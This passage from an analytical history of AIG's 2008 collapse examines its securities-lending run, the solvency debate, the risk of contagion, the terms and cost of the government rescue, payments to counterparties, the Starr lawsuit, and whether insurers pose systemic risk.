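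Robert Willumstad, who became chief executive in June 2008, worried more about securities lending than about the swaps. A swap buyer could demand more collateral only after a downgrade or a fall in the CDO's value, but a bank in the lending programme could ask for its cash back for any reason, including problems of its own or a loss of confidence in AIG. In July he asked Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, whether AIG could borrow from the Fed in an emergency. By Willumstad's account, Geithner replied that such access might set off the run AIG was trying to avoid.

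Banks still rushed to pull their cash from AIG's securities lending programme. They demanded about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September 2008, including the $5.2 billion that AIG repaid on 15 September, and nine of the twelve banks left the programme completely. AIG's life insurers lost about $21 billion on securities lending that year.

### Why AIG could not find the cash

AIG had a trillion dollars of assets but could not find $20 billion or $30 billion, because most of its cash and other liquid assets were in its regulated insurers, where the parent and AIGFP could not easily reach them. According to *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, AIG had about $9 billion of cash available in the second week of September, and its executives were almost certain that it would not last another week.

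AIG was also losing its usual sources of short-term funding. It had about $20 billion of commercial paper outstanding, short-term debt that a company normally repays by selling more of it. On 12 September, investors such as money market funds would not buy enough new paper to replace what fell due. Banks that lent to AIG overnight were becoming nervous about the mortgage securities it offered as collateral. A former AIG executive told the Panel that firms that owed AIG money were "sitting on their hands".

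AIG lined up $20 billion of bank loans and $10 billion from private equity investors over the weekend of 13 September, but the lenders wanted a government guarantee first. On Monday a group of banks considered a larger loan but dropped the idea after Lehman's bankruptcy, when each wanted to keep its cash. State regulators then closed an arrangement through which the parent company had been borrowing from its insurers, and demanded repayment of the existing loans. That was probably the right decision for policyholders, because the parent might never have repaid the money, but it made AIG's cash shortage worse.

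### Would the life insurers have survived?

AIG's life insurers appeared comfortably capitalized at the end of 2008, after receiving $19 billion from the rescue. McDonald and Paulson subtracted that money from the capital of the eleven largest companies involved in securities lending and found that eight would have had negative regulatory capital.

AIG Annuity, in Texas, was the worst case. It had lent out 39.7% of its assets and lost $7.1 billion on the programme, more than the $4.9 billion of capital it had at the start of the year. It reported $3.2 billion of capital at the end of 2008, after receiving $6.0 billion of rescue money. Without that money, its capital would have been $2.8 billion below zero. Under their standard, state regulators must take over an insurer well before that point, when its capital drops below 70% of a level based on the risks it has taken.

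The calculation removes only the rescue money. Without a rescue, the insurers would probably have had to sell more mortgage securities quickly and at lower prices, so their position might have been worse than calculated. The calculation also still includes some $5.4 billion that the parent had contributed before the rescue. Peirce notes that a court might have treated those payments as improper transfers if AIG had gone bankrupt.

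Peirce argues that the official account left out the insurers' half of the story. She quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who blamed AIG's difficulties mainly on collateral calls at AIGFP and described the insurance companies as viable and profitable. He had a reason to stress this, because the Fed could lend only against satisfactory collateral and AIG's consisted largely of shares in its insurers. State regulators wanted to defend their record and AIG wanted to keep selling policies, so it suited all three to treat AIGFP as a rogue unit attached to a sound insurance company. Peirce's account may reflect her opposition to the rescue and much of the regulation that followed, but McDonald and Paulson, using regulatory filings, reach a similar view of the insurers' losses.

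The fullest reply came from a regulator, Dinallo (2009), who said in *Testimony to the United States Senate* that securities lending "did not cause the crisis at AIG". He said regulators had been discussing the programme with AIG since 2006 and had begun working to wind it down in 2007. The American part had shrunk from $76 billion to $58 billion by 12 September 2008. Then the trouble at AIGFP frightened the banks and caused a run. He argued that without AIGFP, regulators would have finished winding down the programme with manageable losses. He also argued that even with a run and no rescue, AIG's life insurers would have stayed solvent, because there were enough assets "in the companies and in the parent".

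He is persuasive on the timing, because banks had renewed their loans for months and then rushed to leave the programme in the same days that the swaps were draining AIG's cash. His account of the regulators' vigilance is harder to confirm. Peirce found no written record of an order to wind down the programme in 2007, and AIG's chief risk officer did not recall the regulators playing a part. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that state regulators had not identified losses in the programme before mid-2007.

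The claim about solvency is even weaker. The Panel objected that the parent's assets could help the life insurers only if AIGFP did not need them, which it called "a big assumption". Dinallo's own wording also changed. In 2009 he said that all the companies would have remained solvent, but a year later he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the losses would not have made the insurers insolvent "as a group".

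The regulators' figures and McDonald and Paulson's differ because they start from different dates. Dinallo started with the $27.1 billion of capital that the life insurers had at the end of 2007, subtracted the $21.3 billion lost on securities lending and added the parent's $5.4 billion, which leaves $11.2 billion. McDonald and Paulson started with the capital at the end of 2008, so their figure also reflects the year's other losses. Their total for the group without the rescue is $3.4 billion, which is much less than Dinallo's but still above zero.

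The total for the eleven companies combines three that would have had $7.8 billion between them with eight that would have been $5.0 billion short. The surplus could have covered the shortfall only if regulators in one state had let a healthy company's money go to a failing company in another. The regulators had just cut off loans to the parent, which showed that they were not inclined to let insurers' money leave.

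David Merkel, a life insurance actuary who had worked for AIG, studied the filings and reached a conclusion between the two sides. He judged that if AIG had not had AIGFP, the company as a whole would probably have survived severe stress without a rescue, but some of its life and mortgage insurers would have failed.

### Short of cash, or insolvent?

AIG ran out of cash, but how to judge its collapse depends on whether it was also insolvent. If its assets were sound but hard to sell, it was the victim of a panic, and its main mistake was relying on short-term funding. If the assets had really lost their value, more time would not have saved it.

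In an earlier version of their paper, McDonald and Paulson describe a firm as illiquid when it cannot quickly sell its assets for what they are worth, and insolvent when its assets are worth less than its debts. Illiquidity can lead to insolvency. For example, a firm with $100 of assets and $90 of debts is solvent, but it becomes insolvent if it has to sell everything at once for $85.

AIG started 2008 with $95.8 billion of equity and lost $99.3 billion over the year, which McDonald and Paulson cite as a reason to doubt that its only problem was liquidity. But $61.7 billion of that loss came in the fourth quarter, after the rescue. AIG lost $13.2 billion in the first half of the year and $24.5 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting those losses from the opening equity leaves about $58 billion at the end of September, even without the capital AIG raised in May. This is only a rough guide,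 because some falls in the value of investments reduce equity without appearing in the reported loss. Even so, AIG was probably solvent on its own books on 16 September, but those books relied on values that its auditors had already found it could not estimate reliably.

Cassano and Hutchings had both called the assets "money good", meaning that they would eventually pay in full whatever their price in the meantime. McDonald and Paulson tested this by looking for write-downs, which are permanent reductions in the amount a security will repay. They checked the securities that government-financed vehicles bought in late 2008, using records up to October 2014.

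| | Bought with securities lending cash | Mostly CDOs insured by AIGFP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of securities with write-downs | 36% | 59% |
| Write-downs as a share of original face value | 5.1% | 12% |

So the securities would not be repaid in full. Further write-downs were likely, because about a third of the principal was still outstanding and losses reach the top slices last.

But the write-downs were much smaller than the price falls of 2008. The vehicles paid about 53 cents on the dollar for the first group of securities and 47 cents for the second, discounts of roughly half. The write-downs came to about 8% and 14% of the amount still outstanding when the vehicles bought the securities, which is a fairer base than the original amount because some borrowers had already repaid their debts.

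It is impossible to tell from the evidence whether the market had panicked and AIG was right about the prices. A price in 2008 had to reflect everything that might happen, including outcomes that never occurred. Suppose a security has an equal chance of repaying $100 or $20. A fair price is $60 at most, and less if buyers want a reward for the risk or for waiting. If it later repays $100, the original price was still fair. In AIG's case, the outcome also included huge government support for banks and the mortgage market, which buyers in September 2008 could not count on. McDonald and Paulson say that even with hindsight it is generally impossible to separate the effect of illiquidity from that of expected losses.

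The write-downs also do not show that AIG was insolvent. They totaled $16.9 billion by late 2014, including losses on parts of the securities in which AIG had no stake. AIG's losses on its two mortgage businesses had reached around $50 billion by the time of the rescue. If AIG had been able to hold on until 2014, in the economy that actually followed, it might well have absorbed the final losses.

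AIG could not wait to see how the securities would turn out, and the people deciding whether to rescue it did not know. Bernanke later described AIG's problem as a classic need for cash, backed by good collateral. But the private banks that examined AIG that week concluded that the whole company might not be worth enough to cover the cash it needed. *September 2008* records that members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, heard at the time that AIG faced a liquidity crisis and that its solvency was unclear.

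## Would AIG's failure have spread, and what did the rescue buy?

The Federal Reserve lent to AIG because its officials feared contagion, the spread of one firm's failure to others through debts, asset sales, withdrawn services or fear. They relied mostly on judgement. *Financial Crisis* (2011), the Government Accountability Office's review of the Fed's help for AIG, found one attempt to measure the danger, and officials could not say whether there had been others. Before Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September, New York Fed staff had looked at past returns on AIG's shares and concluded that the company was not systemically important, meaning its failure would not endanger the whole financial system. Officials said the bankruptcy changed their view.

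Share returns from years when AIG was never close to failing are weak evidence either way. Better evidence comes from investigators, who have since published what many of AIG's creditors stood to lose.

### What the banks stood to lose

If AIG had filed for bankruptcy on 16 September, a bank with swaps from AIGFP would have kept its CDOs and the collateral it already held, because American bankruptcy law exempts derivatives from the usual freeze on creditors' claims. The bank would have become an ordinary unsecured creditor for any collateral it had demanded but not received. McDonald and Paulson therefore treat the unpaid collateral as the bank's direct loss. It came to $11.4 billion for all 21 buyers of multi-sector swaps, and six banks accounted for $10 billion of that.

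| Bank | Equity | Unpaid collateral | Share of equity | Asset sales needed to restore leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | $56.0 billion | $4.2 billion | 7.6% | $128.1 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | $45.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 5.4% | $58.5 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $38.4 billion | $1.0 billion | 2.7% | $23.6 billion |
| UBS | $41.5 billion | $1.0 billion | 2.4% | $43.0 billion |
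| DZ Bank | $10.6 billion | $0.7 billion | 7.0% | $47.4 billion |
| Rabobank | $45.0 billion | $0.6 billion | 1.3% | $11.7 billion |

No bank in the table would have lost as much as 10% of its equity. These losses would have hurt, but they would probably not have bankrupted any of the six.

The true losses could have been smaller, because unsecured creditors usually recover something in a bankruptcy, and GAO notes that some of the banks had bought protection against AIG's default from other firms. They could also have been larger, because the calculation assumes the valuations of 16 September were correct. CDO prices kept falling that autumn, and a bank without its swap would have borne the further losses. The table also covers only the multi-sector swaps, while Bernanke put banks' total exposure to AIG, through loans, credit lines and derivatives, at $50 billion.

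The banks that had borrowed AIG's bonds were safer, because the bonds were usually worth at least as much as the cash the banks had handed over. Their main risk was legal, since the bonds belonged to life insurers and state law governs an insurer's failure. Of the ten states where AIG had life insurers, only Texas had adopted a rule that would clearly have let the banks keep the bonds at once. Texas companies had supplied 58% of the bonds, so it was uncertain whether the banks could have done the same with the other 42%.

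### Forced sales and lost protection

The last column of the table shows how a modest loss might have spread. Goldman had $1,082 billion of assets and $45.6 billion of equity, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Losing $2.5 billion would have cut its equity by 5.4%. To get back to 24 to 1, it would have had to shrink its assets by 5.4% too, or about $58 billion. The same calculation for all six banks gives $312 billion, roughly thirty times their combined loss. Sales on that scale could push down prices, cause losses at other firms that hold the same assets, and make those firms sell as well.

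McDonald and Paulson call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It makes the strong assumptions that every bank returns to its old leverage and does so entirely by selling assets. In practice a bank could issue new shares, keep its profits or live with higher leverage for a while. The loss also shrinks a bank's assets, so the sales needed would be about $10 billion lower in total. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out smaller counterparties and any selling by firms outside the six.

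More importantly, it doesn't show how far prices would have fallen. The $312 billion was about 4.5% of the six banks' assets. They could have sold that amount of US government bonds without much trouble, but not that amount of mortgage securities in September 2008.

The banks would also have been left holding mortgage CDOs with no swaps to protect them, which might have made them less willing to take other risks, including new lending. AIG had another $1.5 trillion of derivatives, mostly interest rate swaps. The possible losses on these were far smaller than $1.5 trillion, because the parties to an interest rate swap exchange only interest payments. But AIG's customers would have had to replace these contracts in the same week that Lehman's customers were replacing theirs.

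The threat to European banks looks like the weakest argument for a rescue. AIGFP's $379 billion of swaps on corporate loans and prime mortgages reduced the capital these banks had to hold. International rules at the time generally required capital of 8% against a corporate loan and 4% against a home loan, so the swaps could have saved the banks at most about $24 billion of capital. Losing that relief would have left them short of a regulatory requirement, but it would not have cost them $24 billion in cash, and regulators could have given them time to adjust. AIG expected the banks to end the swaps anyway once new capital rules applied to them.

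### Short-term lenders, policyholders and fear

AIG had $20 billion of commercial paper outstanding, while Lehman had about $5.7 billion. Money market funds buy a lot of commercial paper and promise investors that they can withdraw a dollar for every dollar they put in. On 16 September the Reserve Primary Fund, which had a little over 1% of its assets in Lehman's debt, could no longer keep that promise. Investors then rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, which threatened the short-term borrowing of companies that had no connection to Lehman.

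An AIG default on three and a half times as much paper would very likely have made that run worse. This contagion route is the best supported because it had just operated on a smaller scale. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the damage would have depended on how much AIG paper each fund held and how much of its value the fund could recover.

Policyholders might also have rushed to withdraw their money. AIG had 76 million customers, and many of those with life insurance or annuities could cash in their policies early. AIG's insurers could not file for federal bankruptcy, so state regulators would have decided their fate. A former AIG executive told GAO that at least three state regulators had said they would seize insurers if the parent went bankrupt, but New York's insurance department told the Congressional Oversight Panel that it would not have seized them, because they were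 well capitalized. Yet by McDonald and Paulson's figures, all three of the New York life insurers they examined would have had negative capital at the end of 2008 without rescue money.

Dinallo, who had run the New York department, wrote in 2010 that state regulators would have seized the insurers and that policyholders would have been paid, possibly after a long delay. That possible delay would have given customers a good reason to cash in early. Regulators told the Panel that even with the rescue, more customers gave up their policies each time bad news about AIG came out. In February 2009, New York Fed staff still feared that an AIG bankruptcy could start a run on the whole life insurance industry. The evidence for a run on AIG's own insurers is much better than the evidence that it would have spread to other insurers.

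Finally, most lenders and investors did not know in September 2008 which banks were exposed to AIG, or by how much. AIG had given Fed officials details of the firms with the largest exposures, but did not publish a list of its counterparties until March 2009, after pressure from Congress and the public. A lender that knew some banks had lost money on AIG, but not which ones, would have had reason to stop lending to all of them. The argument is plausible but hard to test. It also applies to the failure of almost any large financial firm, as McDonald and Paulson acknowledge, so taken alone it would justify rescuing all of them.

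On this evidence, the banks would probably have survived their direct losses, and the serious danger was a wider run on short-term funding. That danger depended heavily on timing. Officials told GAO that if they had prevented Lehman's failure, they would have reassessed how much harm an AIG bankruptcy could do. A former AIG executive said that if AIG's crisis had come first, the Fed would have let it fail.

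### The loan and what followed it

The New York Fed's $85 billion loan was a two-year line of credit secured by AIG's assets. On what it borrowed, AIG had to pay interest of 8.5 percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark for the rate at which banks lent to one another. It also had to pay 8.5% a year on what it did not borrow, which would have been about $7.2 billion a year if it had drawn nothing, and a one-off fee of 2%, or $1.7 billion. The government also took preferred shares that it could convert into 79.9% of the company.

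GAO found that the Fed deliberately made these terms harsher than private financing would have been. AIG's directors considered them unacceptable and tried to negotiate, but the New York Fed refused. Ten of the eleven directors then voted to accept because they saw no alternative but bankruptcy.

AIG had drawn $47.5 billion by 25 September, and its borrowing peaked at $72.3 billion on 22 October. The harsh terms and growing debt soon put AIG's credit rating at risk again, and another downgrade would have brought new collateral calls. The New York Fed first added a separate facility of up to $37.8 billion, which gave AIG cash in exchange for bonds from its lending programme. On 10 November, the day AIG reported its third-quarter loss, the government announced a broader restructuring.

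The restructuring had three parts:

- The Treasury bought $40 billion of preferred shares with money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the bailout fund that Congress had created in October. AIG used the money to pay down the Fed's loan. The Fed then reduced the loan's limit to $60 billion, extended it to five years and cut the interest rate to 3 points above LIBOR.
- The New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane II to buy the remaining mortgage securities from AIG's securities lending programme. It paid $20.5 billion for securities with a face value of $39.3 billion. The Fed lent $19.5 billion of this, and AIG bore the first $1 billion of any loss. The facility for AIG's bonds then closed.
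- A second company, Maiden Lane III, bought most of the CDOs that AIGFP had insured. The banks that sold them cancelled their swaps, which ended the collateral calls on those CDOs. The Fed lent $24.3 billion, and AIG put in $5 billion to absorb the first losses. AIG had to borrow that $5 billion from the Fed as well.

In March 2009, after AIG's heavy fourth-quarter loss, the Treasury promised up to $29.8 billion more. The often quoted total is the sum of the commitments in force that spring.

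| Commitment in spring 2009 | Maximum available |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve loan to AIG | $60.0 billion |
| Federal Reserve loan to Maiden Lane II | $22.5 billion |
| Federal Reserve loan to Maiden Lane III | $30.0 billion |
| Treasury purchases of AIG shares | $69.8 billion |
| Total | $182.3 billion |

AIG never used all of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*, published in 2017, the amount outstanding peaked at $141.8 billion in April 2009. Unlike the $182.3 billion, that figure includes AIG's borrowing from a Fed programme that bought commercial paper from many companies. By late May 2010, the amount outstanding had fallen to about $132 billion.

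### Who was paid, and how much they gained

AIG was generating almost no cash of its own, so the Congressional Oversight Panel could trace much of the government's money to its recipients. The banks that had borrowed AIG's bonds got $43.7 billion. The banks that sold CDOs to Maiden Lane III got $27.1 billion for them, on top of $16.5 billion of collateral that AIG had posted after the rescue began. AIG's insurance companies received $20.9 billion of new capital, including $4.4 billion for life insurers outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Japan.

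The securities lending banks and the swap counterparties received almost the same amount, although most of the public anger was about the swaps. Barclays, the largest recipient in the securities lending programme, got more than Société Générale, the largest seller to Maiden Lane III. But cash received is a poor measure of who benefited, because the securities lending banks returned bonds in exchange, and some of those bonds were worth more than the cash. If AIG had failed, most of these banks could have kept the bonds and lost little.

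The same problem affects the claim that taxpayers gave AIG's swap counterparties $62 billion. That figure is roughly the face value of the CDOs that Maiden Lane III bought. McDonald and Paulson show that the counterparties received this amount in three ways.

- AIG had posted about $18.5 billion of collateral on these CDOs before the rescue. The banks would have kept it in a bankruptcy, so the rescue did not give it to them.
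- AIG posted another $16.5 billion after the rescue, which it could do only with government help.
- Maiden Lane III paid $26.8 billion for the CDOs, which was their estimated market value. The banks gave up assets in return.

Only the collateral AIG posted after the rescue was clearly a gain for the banks. It totaled $17.7 billion across all of AIG's credit default swaps, not just those on the CDOs that Maiden Lane III bought. McDonald and Paulson get this figure by subtracting the $22.4 billion AIG had posted by 16 September from the $40.1 billion it had posted by the end of 2008. The $17.7 billion covers the $11.4 billion shortfall on the day of the rescue and about $6 billion of later collateral calls.

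They describe the $17.7 billion as a lower bound because the banks gained in other ways. Maiden Lane III bought CDOs when there may have been few other buyers. The sale also freed the banks from the risk that AIG would fail later, and they avoided whatever damage an AIG bankruptcy would have done to the rest of their business. Nobody has reliably estimated the value of those benefits.

GAO gives a higher figure for the collateral the government paid for, attributing $20.2 billion to the Fed's loan and $14.8 billion to AIG's own money. The $35 billion total matches the sum of McDonald and Paulson's two figures for collateral on these CDOs, so the disagreement is only over how to divide it. GAO says its figures are not precise. On either estimate, the clear gain was at most about a third of $62 billion.

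### Why the swap counterparties got full value

Suppose a bank owned a CDO with a face value of $100 million and a market value of $47 million, and AIG had posted $53 million of collateral. Maiden Lane III paid the bank $47 million and let it keep the collateral, for a total of $100 million. AIG had promised the bank that amount if the CDO became worthless, but the bank received it years early, while many of these CDOs were still paying.

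The Federal Reserve Board approved Maiden Lane III expecting the New York Fed to negotiate discounts. An adviser had worked out three options that would have saved between $1.1 billion and $6.4 billion. New York Fed officials told GAO that they contacted eight of the sixteen banks on 5 and 6 November and gave them until the evening of the 7th to make an offer. Only one would accept a discount, and only if all the others did too.

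The banks recalled a less determined effort to negotiate discounts. Of the fourteen that GAO interviewed, only five described any request for one. One bank said it had agreed to give up 2%, but then heard that the New York Fed no longer wanted a discount. Two said officials had implied that they might lose emergency help in future if they refused, but the officials denied implying this.

The New York Fed gave several reasons for no longer seeking discounts from the banks. It supervised some of them and thought it would be wrong to coerce them. It wanted to treat them all alike, but the French regulator opposed discounts from French banks. It also wanted an agreement before AIG's results on 10 November, because it expected AIG to be downgraded otherwise. New collateral calls after a downgrade could easily have cost more than the discounts would have saved.

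The New York Fed had also considered having the banks lend part of the money for Maiden Lane III and bear any losses beyond AIG's $5 billion. It rejected this without asking the banks, because an adviser thought the negotiations might take a year or more.

Treating the banks alike also meant that some gained much more than others. The New York Fed's adviser expected one bank's CDOs to lose 75% of their face value in an extreme slump, and another's to lose 1%. The first bank got rid of a dangerous position, while the second gave up protection it would hardly have needed. In principle the New York Fed could have asked the first bank for a larger discount, but officials said they had no time to negotiate separate deals.

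The New York Fed's main weakness in the negotiations was that it could not credibly threaten to let AIG default. It had already lent AIG tens of billions of dollars, which a bankruptcy would have put at risk. The banks knew this, so they had little reason to accept less than their contracts promised. The officials' reasons for not pressing harder in November are convincing, but they mostly result from having lent in September without asking AIG's creditors for anything.

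### Was there another choice?

Officials told the Congressional Oversight Panel that they had faced a "binary choice" between letting AIG fail and rescuing the whole company and paying everyone it owed. Part of their argument was that the Fed could legally make secured loans but could not guarantee AIG's debts. If AIG had paid one large creditor less than it owed, that could also have counted as a default under other contracts, which might have led to the bankruptcy the Fed was trying to prevent.

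The Panel rejected this reasoning. It argued that the government should have worked harder for a private rescue, combined public and private money, or made its help conditional on discounts from AIG's creditors. Another possibility was to finance AIG in bankruptcy, as the government later did with carmakers. The government had left the search for a private loan to JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, which stood to gain from a public rescue. The Panel conceded that a private rescue would have been difficult, "perhaps impossible", and that the options had narrowed sharply by the last few hours.

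Later evidence supports the Panel's complaint that weeks were lost. On 2 September a New York Fed memo described AIG's cash position as precarious. On 9 September Willumstad asked Geithner again about borrowing from the Fed and, by his account, never got an answer. The New York Fed said in its defence that it did not regulate AIG, received its first confidential information about the problem on 12 September, and had spent much of the year watching the big investment banks. That explains the delay, but the delay left officials only a few days to look for other options.

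The criticism is less persuasive about the final days. AIG's estimate of the cash it needed rose from $20–40 billion on 11 and 12 September to $35–124 billion on the 14th. The top figure was for a case in which nearly all its short-term funding disappeared that week. Potential investors told GAO that a deal like this normally took at least four weeks. AIG turned down one $30 billion proposal, but it relied on $20 billion of credit from the Fed.

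The government may also have tried the mixture of public and private money that the Panel wanted. On 15 September bankers were trying to arrange a $75 billion loan from fifteen institutions. A former Treasury official told GAO that Geithner offered $40 billion that evening if the bankers could find the rest, but the effort failed. Two days later a consultant wrote to the Fed about a group of investors willing to take over about $40 billion of the government's loan. Geithner understood that the investors wanted to be repaid before the government, which would have left taxpayers with more of the risk.

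In theory, the government could still have financed a bankruptcy, which would have let it reject some contracts and force losses on unsecured creditors. But even then, the swap buyers could have ended their contracts and kept their collateral, and state regulators might have taken over the insurers. Creditors without collateral, including holders of commercial paper, would have been the most likely to lose money, and the risk of contagion was greatest among them.

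Scott Harrington, an insurance economist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2009 that it was unclear how far the harm from an AIG bankruptcy would have spread beyond the company's own counterparties. The figures for the six banks support his scepticism about direct losses but have little bearing on the concern about money market funds.

The officials' defence therefore works reasonably well for 16 September but not for the weeks before. The Panel also objected that paying every creditor in full suggested the government would do the same for other very large firms, which gives their lenders less reason to worry about risk. According to the Panel, AIG's credit rating in 2010 was five levels higher than it would have been without government support.

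### Did taxpayers make a profit?

In June 2010 the Panel reported that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of federal programmes, expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion on AIG. Instead, the government got back more cash than it had paid out. It sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 and its last rights to buy more in March 2013. The Congressional Research Service gives this breakdown:

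| Form of help | Gain or loss in cash |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve loans to AIG, including the shares that came with the first loan | +$25.7 billion |
| Maiden Lane II and III | +$9.5 billion |
| Federal Reserve purchases of AIG's commercial paper | +$0.4 billion |
| Treasury's TARP investment | −$12.5 billion |
| Total | +$23.1 billion |

The Treasury's method of counting leaves out the commercial paper programme, which gives a profit of $22.7 billion.

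The forecast $36 billion loss and the eventual $23 billion profit differ partly because they cover different things. The Congressional Budget Office does not regularly estimate the cost of Fed lending, so its forecast probably covered only the TARP money. The government lost money on that part, though much less than forecast. The budget office later put the loss at $15 billion, compared with $12.5 billion in cash terms, because it also accounts for what investors would have charged to take the same risk.

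Most of the overall profit came from the shares that the government had demanded with the first loan. It sold them for $17.55 billion. Without them, the profit would have been about $5.5 billion.

Over several years, Maiden Lane II earned about 17% on what it paid for its securities, and Maiden Lane III earned about 35%. McDonald and Paulson compared the individual securities with market indices of similar mortgage debt. The median Maiden Lane II security did 7 percentage points worse than its index, while the median Maiden Lane III security did 14 points better. Much of the gains therefore came from a general recovery in mortgage securities after 2008.

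A cash profit does not show that the government charged a fair price for the risk. Suppose a lender makes a loan with an 80% chance of earning $8 million and a 20% chance of losing $50 million. The lender will usually make money but loses $3.6 million on average, so it charged too little. AIGFP's swaps on mortgage CDOs had also looked profitable for several years.

The government also had to wait for its money. If it had an average of $100 billion outstanding for four years, a $23.1 billion profit would be a return of less than 6% a year. That is well below the rate on the original loan, and AIG was a very risky borrower. On 7 November 2008, the last business day before the government announced the restructuring, insuring AIG's debt against default cost about 43 times as much as it had at the start of the year.

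The cash total leaves out some costs and benefits. Tax rulings let AIG keep using its past losses to reduce its taxes, which is normally not allowed after a change of control, and AIG recorded a $17.7 billion accounting gain from this in 2011. The government may have recovered some of that through a higher price for its AIG shares. The total also excludes any extra risk that other firms took because they expected similar help, and any benefit from avoiding a worse financial crisis, which was the rescue's main purpose. The Congressional Research Service found that no agency had done a full economic assessment.

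### Starr v. United States

The Panel thought the rescue was too generous to AIG's creditors, and Greenberg thought it was too harsh on the shareholders. These complaints can both be right, because creditors were paid in full while shareholders gave up about four-fifths of the company. Greenberg's company Starr International, a major AIG shareholder, sued the government for compensation.

In 2015 the US Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Fed had no legal authority to demand the shares. But it awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shareholders would probably have lost everything. Both sides appealed. On 9 May 2017 a federal appeals court told the lower court to cancel its judgment and dismiss the claim, because the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, which left open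 whether the Fed may demand a company's shares in return for an emergency loan.

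## Was AIG an exception among insurers?

When an insurer fails, usually only its own customers notice, but AIG's failure threatened banks and money market funds all over the world. Economists still disagree about whether the failure revealed a danger in insurance generally or only in the unusual businesses AIG had added.

### The case that ordinary insurance is safe

An ordinary insurer collects premiums before claims arrive, and large claims can take years to settle. A homeowner who loses faith in her insurer can cancel, but she gets back only the unused part of her premium, and the insurer no longer has to cover her house. A bank's depositors, by contrast, can demand all their money immediately, even though the bank has lent it to borrowers who have years to repay.

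The Geneva Association's *Systemic Risk in Insurance* (2010) sets out this argument at length. The association is a research body whose members are the chief executives of about 80 of the world's largest insurers. The report compares how banks and insurers fared from 2007 to early 2010.

| | Banks | Insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit losses | $1,715 billion | $271 billion |
| Credit losses as a share of 2006 equity | 68% | 26% |
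| New capital raised | $1,468 billion | $170 billion |
| New capital as a share of 2006 equity | 58% | 16% |

AIG alone accounted for 36% of the insurers' credit losses and 58% of their new capital. Banks lost about six times as much as insurers in total, but they also started with more equity. As a share of equity, banks lost 2.6 times as much. Insurers' losses were still substantial, at 26% of their equity.

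Harrington (2009) argued in *The Financial Crisis, Systemic Risk, and the Future of Insurance Regulation* that insurers, especially those covering property and liability, hold more capital relative to their debts than banks do. By July 2009, only two insurers besides AIG had taken money from the TARP bailout fund. They received $4.35 billion in total, while the ten largest bank recipients received $190 billion.

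Harrington also looked at earlier crises. In the early 1990s, customers rushed to withdraw money from a few life insurers that had invested heavily in junk bonds or commercial property, but researchers found no sign that financially strong insurers suffered. A hurricane can hurt many insurers at once, but Harrington saw no evidence of significant contagion after such events.

On this view, AIG fell because of business that resembled banking. The Geneva Association names two activities that could endanger the financial system if an insurer ran them badly on a huge scale: trading derivatives outside the insurance companies, and relying on short-term funding, including securities lending. AIG's two big bets closely match these activities. But AIG's regulated life insurers bore most of the securities lending losses, so an ordinary insurer can also do bank-like business.

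The insurance industry had an interest in this argument because it was trying to avoid stricter regulation, and a trade association of mutual insurers funded Harrington's article. That interest matters most in deciding what counts as insurance. The Geneva Association excludes companies that guarantee bonds from its definition, so their failures cannot count against its conclusion.

### The case that insurers have changed

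In *Is the Insurance Industry Systemically Risky?*, Acharya and Richardson accept that it is hard to blame traditional insurers for systemic risk, but they argue that many modern insurers are no longer traditional.

Some life insurers sell investment products with a guaranteed minimum value. Suppose a customer puts $100,000 into shares and the insurer promises that she will get at least that much back. If shares fall by 40% and stay there, the insurer owes her $40,000. It owes the same to every other customer with that guarantee, so selling more policies does not diversify the risk.

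Acharya and Richardson name AIG, Hartford and Lincoln National as aggressive sellers of such guarantees. Hartford and Lincoln were the two other insurers that took TARP money. But the guarantees were only part of the trouble. The Geneva Association reports that they cost Hartford $1.0 billion in the year after mid-2008, while its investments lost $1.7 billion in 2008.

Life insurers may also be more exposed to runs than traditionally thought. Acharya and Richardson cite a projection that customers could withdraw 31% of American life insurers' liabilities under moderate stress and 43% under extreme stress. But many customers would have to pay a penalty to leave early.

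An insurer in trouble can also hurt companies it doesn't insure. At the end of 2010, American life insurers held almost $5 trillion of assets, including 17% of US corporate bonds. One study covering 2001 to 2005 found that insurers short of regulatory capital were more likely to sell bonds after they were downgraded, and that these sales temporarily pushed prices down. If many insurers had to sell during a banking crisis, companies could find it much harder to borrow.

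Acharya and Richardson try to measure the danger by estimating how much capital each firm would lack in a crisis. If a firm has debts D and its shares would be worth E in the crisis, its shortfall is

k(D + E) − E

or zero if that number is negative. Here k is the share of assets that a firm needs as capital, which they set at 8%. For example, take an insurer with debts of $90 billion and shares worth $10 billion that would lose 60% of their value in a crisis. E would then be $4 billion, and the insurer would need 8% of $94 billion, or about $7.5 billion. Its shortfall would be $3.5 billion.

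Adding up these figures, they estimate that American insurers' shortfall rose from about $40 billion before the crisis to $200 billion at its peak, when the whole financial sector's shortfall was around $1 trillion. By 2013 insurers generally accounted for 25–30% of the sector's shortfall but only 22–23% of its assets.

These numbers show that insurers' shares fall heavily when markets do, but not that insurers cause trouble for anyone else. An insurer that only suffers from a banking crisis gets the same score as one that helped start it. The calculation also assumes that a missing dollar of capital does as much harm at an insurer as at a bank, which Acharya and Richardson acknowledge is an open question.

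Despite their different conclusions, both sides see danger in guarantees against economy-wide losses and in short-term funding. They disagree about how common these practices are among insurers, and about whether it counts as systemic harm when insurers stop providing a service the economy needs. Past failures provide better evidence on both points than a formula based on share prices.

### The bond insurers

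Ambac and MBIA are the closest comparison to AIGFP. Both guaranteed bonds, so if a borrower missed a payment, they paid the investor on the original schedule. They began with bonds issued by American cities and states, which rarely default. In the 1990s they moved into securities backed by pools of loans, and later guaranteed mortgage CDOs like those AIGFP covered.

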